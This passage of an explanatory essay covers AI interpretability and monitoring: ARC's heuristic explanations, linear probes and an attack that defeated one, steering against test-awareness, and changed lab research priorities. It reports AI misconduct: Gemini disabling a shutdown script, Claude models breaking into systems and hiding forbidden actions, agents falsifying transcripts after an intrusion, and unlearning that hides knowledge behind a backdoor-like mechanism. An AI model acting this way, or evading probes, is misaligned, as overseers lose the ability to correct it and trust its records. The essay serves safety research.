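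The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is approximation error without any pattern. Suppose an approximation leaves 100 errors, each of size 0.1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors are unrelated, their sum will typically be about 1 in size. But a proof has to allow for a sum of 10, in case they all have the same sign, unless it examines them in enough detail to rule this out. Examining them makes the proof longer. In a model with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is useless.

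### Explanations that only a machine checks

In Gross and colleagues' work, people found the algorithm and computers checked the consequences. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants one algorithm to find explanations and another to check them, even if the explanations are as large as the model itself and no person ever reads them. This goal makes sense if people's understanding is as limited as ARC's Jacob Hilton thinks. *Media Monitor* quotes his estimate of under 0.01%.

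ARC relaxes the requirement for proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose arguments that treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. For the 100 errors, such an argument would start with an estimate of about 1 instead of 10. If someone then showed that 50 of them were copies of a single error, the estimate would rise to about 5. The estimate isn't guaranteed, because an unnoticed relation could make it wrong, but this approach avoids assuming the worst at every step.

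One proposed use is to detect when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. A program would first find an explanation of why the model's outputs looked good during training. It would then check whether that explanation applied to each new output, and raise an alarm if it didn't. This is still an aim, and applying it to a large language model would require a way to find far more complete explanations than current ones.

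Even when a computer checks an explanation, somebody also has to understand the statement it has proved. "The output is the largest number in the list" is easy to write down exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deception. ARC's alarm would partly avoid the need for one by comparing new behaviour with old, but a person would still have to decide whether a new reason for the behaviour was dangerous.

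### An alarm that nobody can explain

Probes are already practical. A probe for harmful requests multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold:

raise an alarm if *w* · *h* > *c*

The weights *w* come from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The model has already computed *h*, so a probe on a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, like Gemma 2 2B's, adds only 2,304 multiplications per token. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists effective, low-compute monitoring with probes among the things that researchers who work with internals can offer.

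A probe can use the result of a model's computation even if nobody knows the steps that led to it. For example, if the model's activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, a probe can use that difference to tell them apart. Developers can test the probe on new examples to measure how many harmful requests it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

But those measurements apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that rises with harmful intent and one that rises with chemistry content. The developers don't know what either number tracks. Their harmful examples all happen to be about making poisons, so they average (2, 2), while their harmless examples average (0, 0). A simple probe adds the two numbers and raises an alarm when the sum is above 2.

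| Request | Harmful intent | Chemistry | Total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a poison | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Recipe for a cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Chemistry homework | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Plan for a fraud | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | no |

The probe classifies poisons and cakes perfectly. Adding homework and fraud to the training examples would improve it, but the developers would have to think of them first. Someone who could read the probe's weights as "harmful intent plus chemistry" would predict its mistakes on both homework and fraud.

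This is a real loss, but using readable parts doesn't automatically prevent it. Google DeepMind's team expected probes built from dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Probes can also fail when someone tries to defeat them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that cut a probe's detection rate to zero, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over training. Henry also says the probes he builds detect the presence of concepts, not intent. A probe for deception might therefore respond to a novel about a con artist.

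Steering without a full explanation has worked on at least one important problem. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never misbehaved, but it said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. The researchers took the difference between activations on pairs of prompts, some as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from the resulting directions. As Henry reports from the model's system card, the model then mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases with some directions, and in between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

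Google DeepMind points out that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and that a direction from one pair of prompts worked best, better than anything from sparse autoencoders. But people still had to interpret the result. Steering away from "fictional scenario" might have changed more than the model's suspicion, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Anthropic thought that noticing a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, which would be less alarming than if the model behaved well only to pass. The 8–9% figure isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

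### Two laboratories change their plans

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team gave three main reasons:

- Newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests and resisting shutdown.
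- Work on complete explanations, including its own, had made disappointing progress.
- Most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of this. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how useful a smaller error would be. It still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody expected.

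In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They were able to explain the behaviour in plain words and successfully test that explanation without needing to look at the model's activations.

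One reader objected under the post that open-ended curiosity drives the most important science, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concedes that this might be right and that its members disagree about it. The team wants some researchers to continue with basic science, but thinks too many already prefer it. A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects for a different reason, arguing that researchers must choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric.

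A task can measure understanding, so the choice isn't that stark. In one experiment the team cites, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it. But the worry about metrics is sound, and the team shares it. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark and miss any serious deception.

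Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more effort into research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into studies that describe a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

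Lindsey wants better monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes its reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the case for relying on simple methods like the one that worked on Gemini. A monitor that inspects activations could be an ordinary probe that nobody can explain.

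The other reason favors readable accounts. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Lindsey sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. A probe's score can help answer these questions, but the public needs the answers in words.

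### Who needs the words

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is an account of this kind. It attributes several break-ins by Claude models partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on an independent review. Outsiders can dispute a diagnosis like "motivated reasoning" or look for it in other models, which they could not do with a list of weights from a probe.

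The evidence behind such accounts matters as much as their wording. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. Henry notes that the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and that METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A readable account based on internals would have given the investigators a source that the agents hadn't written.

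People affected by a single decision need reasons too. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pointed out that the law requires some assessments to be explainable. Someone refused a loan can challenge a reason, such as a debt they have already repaid, but a proof that the bank's model is right 95% of the time gives them nothing to challenge. A false reason would be worse than none, because they would waste effort disputing it. Simon and colleagues similarly point out that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

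Readable accounts are also useful before anyone knows what to test, as they were with the faulty training data that caused Claude to reply in Russian. This is because a probe can find only what its examples illustrate, and a proof covers only the statement someone chose to prove.

Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models treated in this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In some models the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. A low score on the questions couldn't have revealed this, because a model gets the same score whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.
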